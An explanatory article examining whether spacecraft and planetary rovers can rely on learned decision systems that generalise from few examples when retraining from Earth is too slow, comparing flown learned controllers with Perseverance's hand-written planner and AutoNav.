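# Learned decision systems on spacecraft and planetary rovers that cannot be retrained in time: the risks of relying on few-shot generalisation

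## Why some missions must act on what they already know

Radio signals take seconds, minutes or hours to travel between Earth and a spacecraft or planetary rover, so the vehicle must make some decisions before anyone on Earth can respond. Engineers have long handled these cases with rules, physical models and search procedures that they wrote into the software before launch. Some now want to give part of the work to learned decision systems, such as neural networks, which make choices using parameters fitted to data. These systems are most dependable in conditions that resemble their data, but missions to places nobody has visited have very little data from similar conditions and often no practical way to adjust the system after it arrives. How far to trust a system there, based on a handful of relevant examples, is disputed.

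Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter that may hide an ocean under its crust, shows how little data a mission may have to work with. According to a 2012 lander study quoted in *Europa Exploration Philosophy* (2020), there were 15 images of the surface at 9 to 12 metres per pixel, all from the Galileo spacecraft, and one at 6 metres. A car-sized vehicle would fit inside a single pixel of any of them. Water that freezes in a hard vacuum may also form surface features unlike any that earlier landers met. Suppose a rover steering by camera reaches ice with a texture that appears nowhere in its training images. Its network will still output a command, such as go forward, turn left or stop, because it does so for every image, but there is no guarantee that the command is sensible. Earth may be below the horizon, and even if it isn't, a reply would take more than an hour and a half while the battery runs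 down.

### Delay, silence and narrow links

Even on the Moon, help from Earth can be slow or unavailable. A signal gets there in about 1.3 seconds, but Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, allow about five minutes for an answer from the ground, nearly all of it for flight controllers to review the request. At the lunar poles, Earth also periodically sets below the horizon, and a rover without a relay can't get an answer until Earth rises again.

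*Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) gives a communication delay of 8.6 to 40 minutes for the Curiosity rover on Mars, which fits a round trip. Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Guided Diffusion*, put the one-way delay for Europa or Enceladus at nearly 50 minutes and add that outages can last for weeks. That delay is about right for Europa but looks low for Enceladus, which orbits Saturn. Turtle (2024), in *Dragonfly Update*, gives 70 to 90 minutes for Titan, another of Saturn's moons, so a question and its answer take between two and three hours.

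Gaps in contact can matter more than the delay. A lander on Europa might have no orbiter to relay its signals, and *AI Space Cortex* (2025) estimates that it could then reach Earth for about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit of Europa around Jupiter. The Enceladus Orbilander is a proposed craft that would orbit Enceladus and then land on it. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) reports that its 12-hour orbit would limit the number and length of its contacts. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a proposed Mercury lander that would work through six weeks of night with no contact.

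Retraining on Earth is also limited by the capacity of the link, because data must come down and a new model must go up, and the uplink is usually slower. OPS-SAT, a small satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 2019 to test new software, could send data down at up to 50 megabits per second but receive at only 256 kilobits per second. *The OPS-SAT case* (Meoni, Märtens and colleagues, 2024) reports that the satellite could take models of up to 10 MB. Uploading a 10 MB model at full speed would take a little over five minutes, and a satellite in low orbit often has only a few minutes a day in contact with the ground, according to *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022).

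Spacecraft at the outer planets can also send little data back to Earth. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) cites an expected return of a little over 187.5 MB for a 30-day Europa lander, including both science and engineering data. An uncompressed colour picture of 2,500 by 1,950 pixels is about 15 MB, so a dozen would use almost the whole allowance. Compression would make room for more pictures, but not enough for a large training set.

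### Training, inference and the shift between them

Training means fitting a model's parameters to data. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe how a network that controls a spacecraft's orientation learns by trial and error over thousands to millions of simulated runs on a powerful computer on the ground. Inference means running the trained network on new input. It is fast and takes little computation, and the networks are usually small (two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each), so a spacecraft's modest computer can handle it.

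After training, such a controller is typically frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while it operates, and the same observation always yields the same action. Engineers can therefore test on the ground exactly what will fly, but the model will handle a new kind of ice no better after a hundred encounters than after the first. Changing the model requires retraining, in which people fit the parameters again on new data, normally on Earth, then test the result and upload it.

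Hand-written software can also act without human supervision. Dragonfly, a NASA rotorcraft due to launch in 2028 and reach Titan in 2034, will carry out about 350 events between waking for its arrival and separating from its protective shell. *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan* (Wright, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rule-based program coordinates most of them, without input from Earth. To open the first parachute, for example, the software waits for the deceleration to pass 5 g and then fall to the level expected at one and a half times the speed of sound. It then looks for a moment when the tilt is small, and if none comes within five seconds, a timer fires the parachute. An engineer can read each of these rules and say why it is there, which is not true of the thousands of fitted numbers in a neural network. Autonomy is therefore separate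 from learning, and much of the argument over learned systems is only about learning.

Learning is risky in a new place because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. (A single input unlike the training data is an out-of-distribution input.) *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual causes in satellite work as changes of sensor, region, season or atmospheric conditions. It also describes a change of sensor that affected the team's own network, WorldFloods, which marks land, water and cloud in pictures of Earth. The network was trained on calibrated images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellite, at 10 metres per pixel. In 2021 it went into orbit on a different satellite with a basic, uncalibrated colour camera,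 similar to a webcam, that resolved about one kilometre. A version of the network restricted to visible colours gave mostly random noise on that camera's pictures, even though they still showed Earth and the three classes had not changed.

Hand-written software can also be caught out by an unfamiliar destination, because its programmers had to make assumptions about the place. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft first imaged the asteroid Bennu, the surface was much rockier than expected. The mission judged the laser-based navigation planned for touchdown too risky and switched to an experimental method that used camera images, as Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*. They add that the autonomy on today's planetary robots is largely model-based and configured in advance, and that standard models of how wheels and soil interact often break down on poorly known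 ground. Surprises can therefore cause problems for both hand-written and learned software, but the two differ partly in how they fail and partly in how easily people can detect the failure.

Few-shot generalisation is the ability to handle a new class, task or place correctly after only a handful of examples. ESA held a public competition on it, in which entrants tuned a fixed network for the OPS-SAT satellite with ten labelled image patches for each type of land cover. Zero-shot generalisation is the same ability with no examples. Thakker and colleagues, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tested it by running NoMaD, a navigation model that other researchers had trained on driving data from many different robots, with its published parameters. They ran the model first in a simulated Martian landscape and then on a four-legged robot in the laboratory's Mars Yard, an outdoor test ground.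 A safety failure meant that the robot fell or stepped on a high-risk hazard. The failure rate was 100% in the simulation and on both the easy and hard outdoor courses. After they retrained the model with about an hour of local driving data, the rate fell to 30% on the easy course and about 49% on the hard one. NoMaD is only one early model, and newer ones may do better. But a rover's designers cannot collect an hour of local driving data before the first arrival on a new moon.

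### Three senses of "cannot be retrained"

People use the phrase "cannot be retrained" for at least three situations, which call for different amounts of trust in a frozen model.

Some missions can never retrain a learned system, because they lack the data, the link or the time. Data is the obstacle for a first close encounter with a body such as Triton, Neptune's largest moon, which spacecraft have passed only once. Ono and colleagues conclude that missions to such bodies will have to learn in flight. The Europa lander lacks time, since *Assured Autonomy* (2020) gives it about 20 days on the surface. The link would be a smaller problem, because 20 days cover between five and six orbits of Europa, with 40 hours of contact in each, which leaves well over 200 hours for sending new parameters. But a team would first have to collect and label the images, fit the model and test it, and a week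 of this work would use up about a third of the mission.

On other missions, retraining is possible, but not before the decision is due. Dragonfly's lander will drop from its shell about 900 metres above Titan, start its rotors and use a laser scanner and cameras to look for a safe place to land. Any reply from Earth would take more than an hour to arrive, and the craft cannot stop and wait for one. Its software will also disable safe mode (a minimal state in which a spacecraft keeps power and communication and waits for instructions) throughout the entry and descent. After landing, it will fly about once every 16 to 32 Earth days. If part of its flight software were learned, engineers could study the pictures from one flight and retrain that part before the next. Whether a component can be retrained in time therefore depends on the decision it is making, and calling a whole spacecraft "unretrainable"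 usually overstates the case.

Many missions, including most satellites around Earth, can retrain their models, but only slowly. WorldFloods is an example. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues first tried to avoid labelling anything new. They matched the colours of the two cameras statistically and trained on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the coarser resolution, but neither attempt gave satisfactory maps. They then downloaded four pictures from the satellite's own camera, outlined land, water and cloud on them by hand, and cut them into 5,048 overlapping tiles. They tested on each picture in turn after training on the other three. Accuracy rose to about the level the original models had reached on Sentinel-2 images, and in some cases above it.

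Starting the network from its old parameters rather than random ones made little difference, which suggests that it learned mostly from the new pictures and gained little from its earlier training. Upload packets had to stay under 500 KB, so the team chose a network 16 to 28 times smaller than the two larger candidates. The satellite then mapped water with the new parameters, with some false detections in a corner of the image that the lens had darkened.

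The frozen network failed to generalise, and people used the four pictures to repair it, so this was not a case of few-shot generalisation. They saw that its maps were noise and had time to label the pictures, refit the network, test it and send it to the spacecraft. A rover that mistook the same noise for a map of safe ground would not have had that time. Slow repair has a drawback even when it works because, as Meoni and colleagues point out, collecting and labelling data after launch uses up part of a mission's useful life.

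Rovers that can stand still also belong in the slow category. In 2005 the Mars rover Opportunity became stuck in a sand ripple, and people on the ground spent 39 Martian days analysing the problem, planning and sending commands to free it. Its twin, Spirit, sank into soft soil in 2009 and never drove again, despite months of similar work. Having time to think is very valuable, but it did not save Spirit, which had already driven into the soft soil before anyone on Earth knew.

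Retraining does not have to happen on Earth. ESA Φ-lab announced that Oxford University and the company Trillium Technologies had trained a cloud-detection model in flight, aboard a D-Orbit satellite launched in January 2022. Oxford Sparks' *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space* (2023) called it the first time anyone had done so. Izzo and colleagues had written not long before that no mission they knew of had trained a large model on board from start to finish, because suitable hardware, power and data were lacking. They thought the ability might become essential in deep space. It may, but learning to land is much harder than learning to detect clouds. A satellite over Earth sees clouds on every orbit and loses little by misjudging one, whereas a lander may have a single example of what matters, nobody to tell it the right answer, and no way to survive its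 first error.

### Three positions

One position is to let learned systems adapt and act. Ono and colleagues argue that cruises of a decade or more make it impossible to explore the outer Solar System by sending one improved mission after another, as NASA did at Mars, so a single spacecraft has to learn on site and make decisions that people on the ground make now. A second position is to keep hand-written software and a ground in the loop, meaning that people on Earth review or approve a decision before the spacecraft carries it out. This is close to what Huang and colleagues describe as the practice on flown missions, where the software runs procedures validated before launch and stops and waits when it meets something outside them. A third position is to let a learned system act within enforced limits. Hobbs and colleagues propose doing this with a watchdog, which monitors the network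 for signs that it is about to perform badly, and a guardrail, a separate mechanism that blocks or replaces any command that would break a stated limit.

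## The case for learned systems that adapt and act alone

Researchers who want learned systems to adapt and act alone mostly want this for particular decisions, such as where to place a wheel or which picture to keep. Few would let a neural network that keeps changing control a whole spacecraft. For the narrower decisions, they argue that waiting for instructions from Earth loses scientific observations and sometimes the vehicle, that engineers can't write rules for terrain nobody has seen, and that labelled examples will always be scarce.

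### Waiting, rules and labels

Even on the Moon, waiting for approval slows a rover down. If each answer takes about five minutes, a rover that needs approval for every turn can make at most a dozen turns an hour. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) want to avoid these waits in CADRE, a team of three small lunar rovers. JPL's *CADRE AAMAS Slides* give the reason: today's way of running missions does not scale to teams of robots. Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, wrote in September that NASA planned the launch for late 2026. The rovers would map a patch of the Moon's near side for about two weeks, with nobody approving each turn.

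Delay can also lead to the loss of the vehicle. Spirit might have survived if its software had detected early that the soil was giving way and had backed the rover out. But a hand-written check on wheel slip could have raised the same alarm, and Perseverance's hand-written onboard planner has increased the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Advocates therefore need the argument about rules to justify learned systems, rather than autonomy alone.

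An engineer can write a good rule only about something people already know. A 15-degree slope limit makes sense for sand whose grip someone has measured, but nobody knows how well a wheel would grip Europa's ice. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first neural network to turn a satellite in orbit, makes a similar point about classical controllers, which take a long time to design and are sensitive to errors in the model behind them. For deep-space probes, engineers often can't model the conditions accurately before launch or keep tuning the software in flight.

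Djebko and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The engineers randomly vary the simulated world between runs, so the network has to cope with a range of conditions rather than a single best guess. Somebody still has to choose that range, and Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to fail outside it. Estimating how much conditions could vary is easier than guessing exactly what a place is like, but it may still be hard for Europa.

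The Advanced Concepts Team, ESA's in-house group for speculative research, makes the argument about labels most clearly. The team helped to run the OPS-SAT competition. SmallSat News' *Latest public challenge from ESA* (2022) reports that entrants had 26 full-sized pictures from the satellite and only 80 labels for eight types of land cover, whereas the usual approach uses thousands or millions of images. Dario Izzo, who headed the team, compared the task to a person recognising cats after a few glimpses. He said that future missions will need systems that can form a concept from a few examples, but that there was no commonly recognised way to build one.

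### Adapting without full retraining

Most of the proposed methods begin with an encoder, a network that engineers train on Earth, where data is plentiful. It turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and similar pictures should get similar lists. Advocates hope that an encoder trained on familiar places will also give similar lists to similar pictures of an unfamiliar place. If it does, the spacecraft can leave the encoder unchanged and has very little left to learn.

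**Distance to a class average.** The simplest method needs no fitting at all. Let *f* be the frozen encoder, and let class *k* have *n* labelled examples, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The system encodes the examples and takes their average, which researchers call the prototype of the class:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

It then gives a new picture *x* the label of the nearest average:

$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\min_k \; \lVert f(x) - c_k \rVert^2$$

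Suppose a rover's encoder reduces each picture to two numbers, though real encoders use a hundred or more. Three pictures of firm ground come out as (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), so their average is (2, 2). Three pictures of loose ground come out as (6, 5), (7, 7) and (8, 6), so their average is (7, 6). The rover then photographs a new patch, which the encoder places at (5, 4). The patch's squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13 from the firm average and 2² + 2² = 8 from the loose average, so the system labels the patch loose.

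A common way to turn the distances into probabilities is to give each class a weight of *e* to the power of minus its squared distance, then divide each weight by their sum. Here that makes loose ground about 99% probable. If the rover later obtains three labelled pictures of a crusted frost, and their encodings average (4, 5), the same patch is at a squared distance of only 2 from the new class and is reclassified as crusted frost. Adding the class leaves the encoder unchanged and requires the rover to store only two more numbers.

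Suppose the encoder places a picture at (30, −20), far from all the examples. The system still classifies it as loose ground, with a probability of almost 1, because the formula compares the distances only with one another.

A network's last layer combines the numbers produced by the encoder into a decision. For a yes-or-no question, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. To refit this layer on board, the computer encodes the labelled pictures once. It then repeatedly compares the layer's outputs with the labels and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, until the error stops shrinking.

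Unlike a plain average, a fitted layer can give more weight to the numbers that matter for the question, but it needs more examples to learn which ones those are. If an encoder produces 128 numbers, the layer has 129 parameters to fit. With ten examples of each class, many settings of those parameters will usually separate the examples perfectly, and the examples provide no basis for choosing among them.

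**Memory and context.** A system can also adapt with every parameter frozen, provided that its output depends on what has already happened as well as on the latest input. Suppose a rover turns its wheels far enough to cover a metre and measures only 60 centimetres of progress. A network with memory combines the command, the result and its previous memory into a new list of numbers, which in effect records that this ground is slippery. In symbols, the memory is

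$$h_t = g_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

where *o* is the observation and *a* the action. The next action depends on *h*, and the parameters *θ* never change.

In meta-reinforcement learning, engineers train such a network in many simulated worlds, each with its own soil, friction or gravity, and reward it for its results over a whole run. The network has no direct information about which world it is in, so training favours behaviour that quickly reveals this and then uses it. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 papers, mentions a version whose memory holds probabilities, as well as model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a set of starting parameters from which a network can adapt quickly. The latter method does change parameters during use, so it is more like refitting a layer. Lu and colleagues caution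 that a memory can summarise past observations without being a well-calibrated estimate of the situation.

Large pretrained models, such as the ones behind chatbots, use context in much the same way. Given a few labelled pictures followed by an unlabelled one, a model will often supply the missing label without any change to its parameters. The Perseverance team has used a model of this kind to plan drives on Mars, though not for few-shot learning. Slides from the National Academies date the first route planned by a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to 8 December 2025. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports that the rover drove a total of 456 metres on two days, following AI-generated waypoints. The model identified hazards such as sand and boulders, according to Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover*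 (2026). It did a job that human drivers on Earth normally do, and it did not run on the rover. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that such models can interpret Martian terrain, but it doesn't show whether one could adapt while out of contact.

### What has flown and what has driven

In 2022, Oxford and Trillium trained a cloud detector in orbit by refitting its last layer. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* that they had trained the encoder, RaVAEn, on the ground with Sentinel-2 images. The encoder compresses a tile of 32 by 32 pixels in four colour bands, or 4,096 values, to 128 numbers. It stayed frozen in orbit, and the satellite's computer fitted only a 129-parameter classifier that decided whether a tile contained cloud.

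The work was light enough for the hardware. Encoding the 225 tiles of an area 4.8 kilometres on a side took 0.11 seconds, and one pass through the training examples took 0.091 seconds. The finished classifier found about 95% of the cloudy tiles, and about 97% of the tiles it marked as cloudy were cloudy. The encoder and the classifier were learned, but engineers supplied the procedure for cutting up images, the training program and the 50% threshold for calling a tile cloudy.

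Růžička and colleagues call this few-shot training, but they used 1,305 labelled tiles, far more than the handful that a mission to an unknown surface would have. The tiles also came from a Sentinel-2 dataset, not the satellite's own camera, so neither the place nor the sensor was new to the encoder. The flight showed that on-board training takes little computing, but it did not address the harder problem of where the labels come from. Růžička and colleagues acknowledge that on-board training needs reliable annotation. They suggest that an instrument could carry samples of known material, that a satellite could pass over a place whose state is already known, or that a better-equipped satellite could supply the labels. A rover could carry the samples, but they would help it recalibrate its camera more than identify an ice that nobody has seen.

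Few flights seem to have built on this experiment. *On-orbit model training for satellite imagery with label proportions* (2023) proposes a way to make labels small enough to send up. Instead of outlining every field and forest, people on the ground would tell the satellite what share of a district each type of land cover takes up. One pass through the training data took less than 20 seconds on a computer on the ground, which the paper calls a "dim light of feasibility" for training in orbit. Satellites can also adapt without retraining, by switching between frozen models. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) outlines a workflow in which an onboard controller picks a model to suit the task, the observation and the resources available at the time.

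The University of Würzburg's controller is stronger evidence for letting a learned system act, because the network itself turned the spacecraft. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025, turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. Once a second, the network reads 39 numbers and sets the torque on each wheel. The numbers include the satellite's present and previous states and the last command, a very short memory from which the network can work out how the satellite responded. The network fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes, and a calculation takes 38 milliseconds on a simple microcontroller.

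Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation. They varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis, and also varied its orbit, sensor noise and magnetic disturbances. The last round of training ran for a billion one-second steps, about 32 years of simulated time. In the first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, an early version brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds, under limits on wheel speed and torque that its training had not included. The team then retrained the network on the ground with those limits, in a simulation refined with measurements from the flight, and flew it in December.

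Unlike the simulated wheels, the real ones could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after switching on, and near zero speed they sometimes stopped responding altogether. Djebko and colleagues deliberately left this behaviour out of the simulation to see whether the network could cope with it unprepared. On 17 December the network made seven turns in a row and settled within one degree each time, though it took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. It also succeeded in all six turns of a more varied set.

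InnoCube's hand-written controller met the same one-degree standard in three of the seven turns and two of the six. The comparison is unfair, because the satellite's main mission required an accuracy of only 17 degrees and nobody had tuned the older controller to do better. The satellite also has no star camera, so both sets of errors are measured against an orientation estimated from its gyroscopes.

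Only the choice of torques was learned. Engineers wrote the software that estimates orientation. They also wrote a monitor, the Safety Cage, that switches the network off if the satellite breaks a limit, for instance by turning faster than 20 degrees a second. The monitor never had to switch the network off. Doing so would have caused little harm, because InnoCube's solar panels collect enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

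These results are good evidence for zero-shot transfer when the equations are known but some of their parameters are not. A rigid body in orbit obeys the same laws of rotation everywhere, and the malfunctioning wheels disturbed a problem that was otherwise close to what the network had been trained on. New terrain can differ from the training terrain in kind as well as in degree. Djebko and colleagues present the method as a supplement to established control theory, not a replacement for it.

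JPL's prototype rover ERNEST addresses the terrain problem more directly. It is 1.2 metres long and has four wheels on a powered suspension, which lets it lift each wheel and climb over obstacles that would stop Curiosity or Perseverance. According to JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026), the team first measured how the real rover responded to various kinds of ground and fed the data into a simulator. They then used reinforcement learning to train ERNEST's software to control the suspension, sometimes running thousands of hours of simulated tests in a single weekend. The rover then crossed sand ripples, rubble, steps and steep slopes in the Mars Yard without a human driver.

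In March 2026 the same rover covered about 26 kilometres of the Colorado Desert in southern California. It drove for 37 hours over seven days, sometimes at night or in the long shadows of dawn. It reached one kilometre an hour, about ten times the top speed at which NASA's Mars rovers can navigate. Engineers followed it and intervened little.

JPL describes ERNEST's climbing as learned, but not the navigation it used to drive 26 kilometres in the desert. JPL's *Desert Field Test With NASA Advanced Rover Prototype* refers only to autonomy software for a possible lunar mission. Combining the learned climbing with long-range navigation is a new project. ERNEST is therefore evidence that a skill learned in simulation can work on real obstacles in a test yard. Its desert drive shows that autonomy can extend a rover's range, whether or not any of the software was learned.

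NASA's ASTRA project, led by Bethany Theiling of the Goddard Space Flight Center, tested a team of robots in July 2026. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *NASA испытало рой роботов, который сам решает, что исследовать* that a drone scouted from the air, one rover mapped the ground with a laser scanner, and another collected samples with a robotic arm. People gave the drone scientific goals and it chose a location. The software then assigned the job to one of the vehicles based on each one's speed, distance from the target and access to it, the risk, and the relative value of a map and a sample. When the drone spotted a site that was not in the plan, it kept to its task and the software sent another vehicle to look.

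According to Antipov (2026), in *NASA научило роботов исследовать другие миры без подсказок с Земли*, people set the scientific priorities and the acceptable level of risk in advance. Both writers attribute the choices to artificial intelligence, but hand-written software can also weigh a list of criteria under fixed priorities, and neither writer identifies anything that ASTRA learned from data. The test therefore adds little to the argument for learning. It does support the argument about waiting, since a team that had to ask Earth about the extra site might have moved on before the answer came.

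### The objection from testing

When a system changes after launch, nobody has examined the version that makes the decisions, so engineers lose the main advantage of a frozen model. Small datasets make this problem worse because a single mistake can have a large effect. In the rover example, suppose the picture of loose ground at (8, 6) is stored with the label "firm". The firm average moves to (3.5, 3) and the loose average to (6.5, 6). The patch at (5, 4), which the system had correctly classified as loose, is now nearer to the firm average, and the rover drives onto it.

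The rover also cannot easily test what it has learned. If it has ten labelled pictures and learns from all of them, it has none left for a test. If it finds ten more, it can test on those, but a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 tries, so even a perfect score would not be very reassuring.

The best reply is that the frozen system is also untested in the new conditions, however thoroughly engineers may have tested it in the old ones. Had the WorldFloods network been left frozen, it would have kept producing noise from its new camera's images. On this view, the fair comparison is between two untested systems, and only the adapted one has any information about the new conditions. This is a good argument when the old system has plainly stopped working. It is weaker when the old system still partly works, because a bad update can then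 make things worse and nobody on Earth will know for hours.

Advocates can also point out that these updates change few numbers. Refitting a last layer like the one in orbit alters 129 numbers, and updating a class average alters one short list. Engineers could limit how far an average may move in one step. In the example, the wrong label shifted the firm average by 1.8 units, so a limit of one unit would have blocked that update. That limit would also have blocked a surprising but correct label, and in a new place the surprising examples are often the ones worth learning from.

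A more ambitious reply is to test the process of adaptation itself. Before launch, engineers can put a system through thousands of simulated worlds, let it adapt to each, and count how often it then performs well. This approach suits memory-based systems because they fly with the same parameters that were tested. However, these systems can respond to the same image with different commands depending on what came before it, so there are far more cases to test. Whether the results hold also depends on whether the real destination resembles the simulated ones. Lu and colleagues found that the evidence for reinforcement learning in space still comes mostly from simulation, and that any safety claim depends on its assumptions.

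The objection is much weaker for decisions that a mission can undo. A cloud classifier that learns the wrong thing wastes some storage until someone restores the old parameters, and InnoCube can hold several networks for its operators to switch between. For decisions that could end the mission, even some enthusiasts want more than adaptation. One is Banerjee, a Stanford University researcher whose laboratory used AI to help a free-flying robot navigate the International Space Station. Banerjee argues in TUN's *AI Helps Free-Flying NASA Robot Navigate the Space Station* that people will not always be able to steer distant robots from the ground, but the autonomy Banerjee calls essential is "autonomy with built-in guarantees".

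## The case for hand-written software and decisions made on Earth

Mission assurance engineers review and test a spacecraft until they have good reasons to expect it to succeed. They have grounds to be wary of learned systems, mainly because a planetary mission usually has only one vehicle. A company that runs thousands of delivery robots can lose a few, study what went wrong and correct the rest, but if a lander makes the wrong choice 900 metres above Titan, there is no second lander to correct. The engineers therefore want to know why the software should make the right choice, as well as how often it has done so in simulation.

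Engineers can explain the decisions of hand-written software more easily than those of a neural network. Someone chose each rule for a reason, so a parachute specialist, for example, can read a rule before launch and object to a number in it. Engineers can also test each rule on its own. If the vehicle does something odd in flight, they can trace the behaviour to a particular line, number or missing check. They can reproduce a frozen neural network's decision by rerunning it, but this doesn't give them a reason for the decision that a reviewer could dispute.

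This position allows autonomy as long as engineers wrote the procedure. The best evidence for this position comes from Perseverance, where one hand-written program schedules the rover's day and another steers it between points that people choose.

### A planner that does not learn

For more than two years after Perseverance landed in February 2021, people on Earth set the time of each activity in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would last or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time and energy, some of which the rover never used (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). On 5 October 2023 the mission handed the timing to the On-Board Planner, a program that runs on the rover. Chien and colleagues call it artificial intelligence, a term that has long covered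 search and planning as well as learning. But engineers wrote the planner's scheduling procedure, and the planner does not learn from experience.

People still choose what the rover should do. They send up a plan that lists the activities, when each may start, which ones depend on others and which are optional. The plan also sets limits, such as the lowest charge the battery may reach. The rover's planner takes the activities one at a time. It begins with the permitted start times and removes those at which the rover would be short of power, energy or some other resource, or at which a prerequisite activity would be unfinished. It also makes room for any heating that the motors or instruments need, then schedules the activity for one of the remaining times.

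The planner does not backtrack, meaning it never moves an activity it has already placed to make room for one it considers later. Suppose the rover is awake from 10:00 to 14:00, and the first activity on the list is an hour of imaging that may start at any time up to 13:00. The planner puts it at 10:00. The second activity is a three-hour drive that must start by 10:30. The imaging runs until 11:00, so the planner leaves the drive out, even though both would fit if the imaging moved to 13:00.

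A planner that backtracked would find that arrangement, but its search could take far too long. Perseverance has carried out about 18 requested activities per Martian day under the planner. If each had ten possible start times, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations, whereas placing the activities one at a time requires checking at most 180 start times. The rover's main processor runs at 133 megahertz and divides its time among about 90 tasks. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, say the processor has about a fiftieth of a modern phone's computing power, and explain that avoiding backtracking keeps the estimated time for each run below 30 seconds. In the first year, a run took six seconds on average.

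The people who write the plan can work around this weakness. They know the order in which the planner will search on a given day (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*), so in the example they could put the drive first.

The planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also starts it about once an hour while the rover is awake. Altogether it runs about 16 times per Martian day. A simpler program handles small changes by checking once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait.

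The team gave up some efficiency to make the planner easier to check. Chien reports that they proved its search always ends, partly by replacing an open-ended calculation with a table lookup. While the planner runs, the rover has to keep to its old schedule for a short period. The team developed a model to adjust the length of that period by predicting how long each run would take, but they decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing, and flew a fixed length instead.

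They also limited what the planner can control. It can't change when the rover communicates with Earth, and it starts activities through the same kind of command sequences that people used before. The fault monitors that protect the rover from human mistakes also protect it from mistakes by the planner.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 Martian days, during which the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. While following one of these plans, the rover drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, a rock that might preserve traces of ancient microbes. Besides the gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity that Aerospace America reported, Chien and colleagues describe a significant fall in the rover's idle time. Part of the benefit comes from optional activities, which run only if there is time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more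 than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the regular activities.

The planner has had faults too. Gaines counts five incident reports in the first year that involved flaws in its code, two of which led to a lost activity. A tool on the ground can rerun the planner's code from the conditions recorded in flight and show every step. An engineer might learn, for example, that an activity missed its slot because a motor needed ten more minutes of heating.

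The planner's record is weaker evidence about unfamiliar places. The team began its main tests after about 500 Martian days of operations, so it could use real plans and measurements from the same rover. Reich and Chien explain that these replaced a formal set of randomised simulations, which would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. A first mission to Europa would lack this local experience. The results also count against part of the traditional position, because the gain came from moving timing decisions from Earth to the rover.

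### How AutoNav checks the ground

AutoNav, the rover's driving software, is a better test because it regularly drives the rover across ground that no vehicle has visited. People on Earth choose waypoints using pictures from orbit. The rover photographs the terrain as it drives, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and picks a route between the waypoints. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover processes 600,000 measurement points each time it scans the terrain, compared with 20 for Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover.

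*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks. For each short move, normally about a metre, the software draws a box around everywhere a wheel might end up, and makes the box larger where it predicts more slip. It uses the map to work out how far the rover could tilt, how far a wheel could drop and how much room would remain under the body. If every route breaks a limit, the rover stops. A separate check reads the actual tilt eight times a second and halts the drive if the tilt passes 25 degrees.

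The expected slip comes from a table that engineers compiled from the Curiosity rover's drives and from tests with Perseverance's twin on Earth. AutoNav therefore contains numbers drawn from data, so the line between hand-written and learned software isn't perfectly sharp. But each entry in the table has a plain meaning, such as the slip to expect at a tilt of 14 degrees, and an engineer can compare it with the rover's actual slip.

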